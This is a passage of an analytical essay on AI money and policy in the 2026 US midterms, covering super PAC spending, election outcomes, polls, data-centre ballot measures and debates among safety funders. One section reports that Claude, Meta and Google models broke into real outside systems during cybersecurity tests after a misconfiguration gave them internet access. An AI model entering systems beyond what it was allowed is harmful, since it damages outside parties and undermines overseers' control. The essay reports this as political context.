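On either count the safety side spent more, although in July it had been far behind in fundraising.

Committees filed another round of reports on 3 December, covering 15 October to 23 November. Political Wire's *Dark Money and Sly Tricks Were Everywhere* (2026) quotes the New York Times as finding that these revealed many late manoeuvres but not all the donors behind them. The reports are more useful for tracing who paid than for updating the spending totals, which are unlikely to change much because super PACs must disclose late spending for or against a candidate within a day.

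### Results in a Democratic wave

Candidates backed by Leading the Future lost the three competitive general-election races that Gage lists. The most expensive was the South Carolina Senate race, where two of the network's super PACs spent a reported $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". The network had more success in safe seats. PaidForPolitics calculates that 69 per cent of the $6.8 million the industry side spent on decided general-election races went to the winning side.

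Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed ten candidates in the general election, nine of them Republicans, and all ten lost. Counting each group's targets separately gives 11, because both opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio.

The defeat of all ten targeted Republicans is weaker evidence of the groups' influence than it looks, because the Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, calls this by some measures the party's best result since Watergate. If the national swing alone gave each target an 80 per cent chance of losing, and the races were independent, all ten would lose about 11 per cent of the time. With a 90 per cent chance each, they would all lose about 35 per cent of the time. A national swing also moves races together, which makes a clean sweep more likely than these figures suggest. The groups announced their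 campaigns in October, when polls could already show which Republicans were in trouble.

Public First's record is a better test, because the group backed candidates from both parties on the same issue. The Democrats it backed won, including Scott Wiener, the Californian legislator who wrote SB 1047. Most of the Republicans it backed lost, though Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska kept his seat. In Florida's 25th district, Public First backed a Republican, Scott Singer, and Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won. In these races, a candidate's party predicted the result much better than which side of the AI industry funded them.

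A swing from Republicans to Democrats can't explain one defeat. Representative Jimmy Gomez of California, a Democrat whom Leading the Future had supported and Guardrails Alliance had opposed, lost to Angela Gonzales-Torres, a democratic socialist. But she may have won for reasons unrelated to AI.

### How much voters cared

In an exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. More people said this about other issues, including government corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*. In another poll, taken before the election, fewer than 0.5 per cent of voters named AI or data centres as their single most important issue, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*. The two results are compatible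 because many people will agree that AI matters when a pollster mentions it, but very few put it first.

Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democratic campaigns or their allies paid for messages about holding technology companies to account. It found only two such advertisements mentioning the big technology companies between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against those companies and wants Democrats to keep attacking them, but it reasonably argues that campaigns test a message before spending heavily on it. The spending therefore shows that strategists expected these messages to work, but it can't show that the advertisements won votes, since Democrats were gaining almost everywhere.

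The advertisements made industry money a liability in some places. One in North Carolina attacked the Republican Laurie Buckhout over her support from an AI super PAC, and she lost. Guardrails Alliance has said it wants to make such money "politically toxic", and it is probably closer to that goal than to changing how most people vote. In October, even OpenAI's Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

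### The data-centre votes

Voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states and went against the industry in 40. Almost 20 of these measures were in Ohio, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. These results are better evidence of public opinion than the congressional results, because people were voting directly on data centres. But campaigners mostly get local measures onto the ballot where residents are already angry, so 40 out of 41 isn't an estimate of national opinion.

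The votes also provide little evidence of voters' views on extinction or the testing of advanced models. Tech Oversight found that the most common messages tied technology companies and data centres to living costs or political corruption. A household worried about its electricity bill would be satisfied if the company paid for its own power or built its data centre in the next county, but neither change would reduce the danger that PauseAI and other AI membership groups organised to prevent.

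Some opponents of data centres also distrust Anthropic, the safety side's main funder. In *The Fight Against Big Tech’s AI Takeover Must Continue Past the Midterms*, Austin McCoy (2026) groups Anthropic with OpenAI and Meta among the companies trying to convince the public that AI is inevitable. He treats the fight over data centres as part of a wider struggle against a technology oligarchy, and wants workers and communities to direct technology towards socially useful ends. Many safety campaigners could agree with some of this, but people who see Anthropic as part of the problem might not ally with a network it funds.

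The measures may still slow AI development. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45 per cent of the planned expansion of American data-centre capacity. Companies need data centres to train and run large models, so people who want a pause could get part of one from voters with other concerns. How much the measures slow development depends on whether companies can build elsewhere. For now, local grievances have overtaken the safety groups' demands in public support but have not replaced them, because the groups still have their own money and candidates.

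### Leicht's objection to a single bet

Leicht's essay *The Flood*, written before the election and the disclosures about break-ins, criticises the safety donors for staking too much on one political strategy. His main example is a draft law by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. It would have turned the most ambitious state rules on advanced AI into federal law, made them easier to enforce, and strengthened the government's AI testing centre. In return, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development, as the industry wanted.

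Prominent safety groups rejected it outright. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has links to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan that did not mention the safety provisions. One ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

Leicht thinks they had two reasons. They expected a better offer later, as public concern grew. They also belonged to the alliance that had defeated the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, and most of its members, such as unions and child-safety groups, would never give up state laws in exchange for rules about advanced models. He accepts that both reasons were defensible and that the bill would probably have failed anyway. He worries about the next politician with an unusual proposal, who has now seen what happened to Trahan.

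Leicht would prefer many separate organisations, so that a conservative, a pro-technology moderate and a left-wing populist could each hear the case for AI safety from people they trust. Concentrated spending is also easy to attack. The two sides spent more than $20 million on the fight over Bores, and Leicht thinks such contests lead other candidates to avoid the subject.

The election partly vindicated the groups he criticises. They had counted on their position improving with time, and the new Congress will probably be much friendlier to regulation than the old one. Their electoral spending was also less one-sided than their lobbying, since $7.9 million of the Public First network's $26.8 million went through its Republican arm. But most of that arm's general-election candidates lost, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. If the Democrats have 56 seats, as Hashim thought possible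 the morning after the election, they will need four Republican votes, and the safety groups have few Republican allies to help win them.

### The break-ins as trigger events

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to be attacking simulated targets, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems. By 11 September many politicians wanted immediate action, according to Janssen (2026), in *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*

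Leading the Future, Public First and Guardrails Alliance all existed before the first disclosure, as did the Trahan–Obernolte draft and the state laws it built on. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, attracted attention only in October, three weeks before the election, and may have been responding to the incidents or simply to the election. President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, was more clearly a reaction to the incidents. At its first meeting, in October, it commissioned a report on AI risks, including loss of control over models, and told one official to set up a system for reporting incidents.

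In Kingdon's terms, a policy window seemed to be opening, and a detailed proposal was already written. But the groups with the money to promote it had spent the early summer fighting it. Preparation had not produced agreement on the proposal, and the incidents did not settle the main dispute, which was over state laws.

The incidents did more visible damage to Leading the Future, which had started first. It had committed itself to overriding state laws, and Hashim and Irwin argue that the backlash made this untenable without an equivalent federal standard. The network reported no new donations between July and September. Under pressure from OpenAI's staff, Brockman withdrew what seems to have been a second $25 million donation. Another backer, the investor Ron Conway, made it known that he regretted donating. By October the network was spending $200,000 to support a co-sponsor of the AI Kill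 Switch Act. It finished the election with more than $20 million unspent and says it is preparing for 2028.

Hashim and Irwin are not neutral on this, since their publication's reporting may have helped turn OpenAI's staff against the donation. The network had also begun to retreat after the Bores primary, before the first disclosure. Even so, the network illustrates the risk Collingridge's dilemma creates for early organisers. It chose its main demand in 2025, and a year later events had made that demand much harder to defend.

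Tomorrow Together is evidence that a super PAC can also start late. Within weeks of announcing its first spending, it had the donors, experienced staff and vulnerable opponents it needed. PauseAI took three years to build a modest federation. Early organising probably matters less for groups that buy advertising than for those that need members or a finished bill.

None of the networks had won a federal law by the election. Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act was still a bill. Hashim expects Congress to pass a stronger law in early 2027, requiring testing and government approval for the most powerful models, though Trump would have to sign it. More than 30 local measures restricting data centres have already passed.
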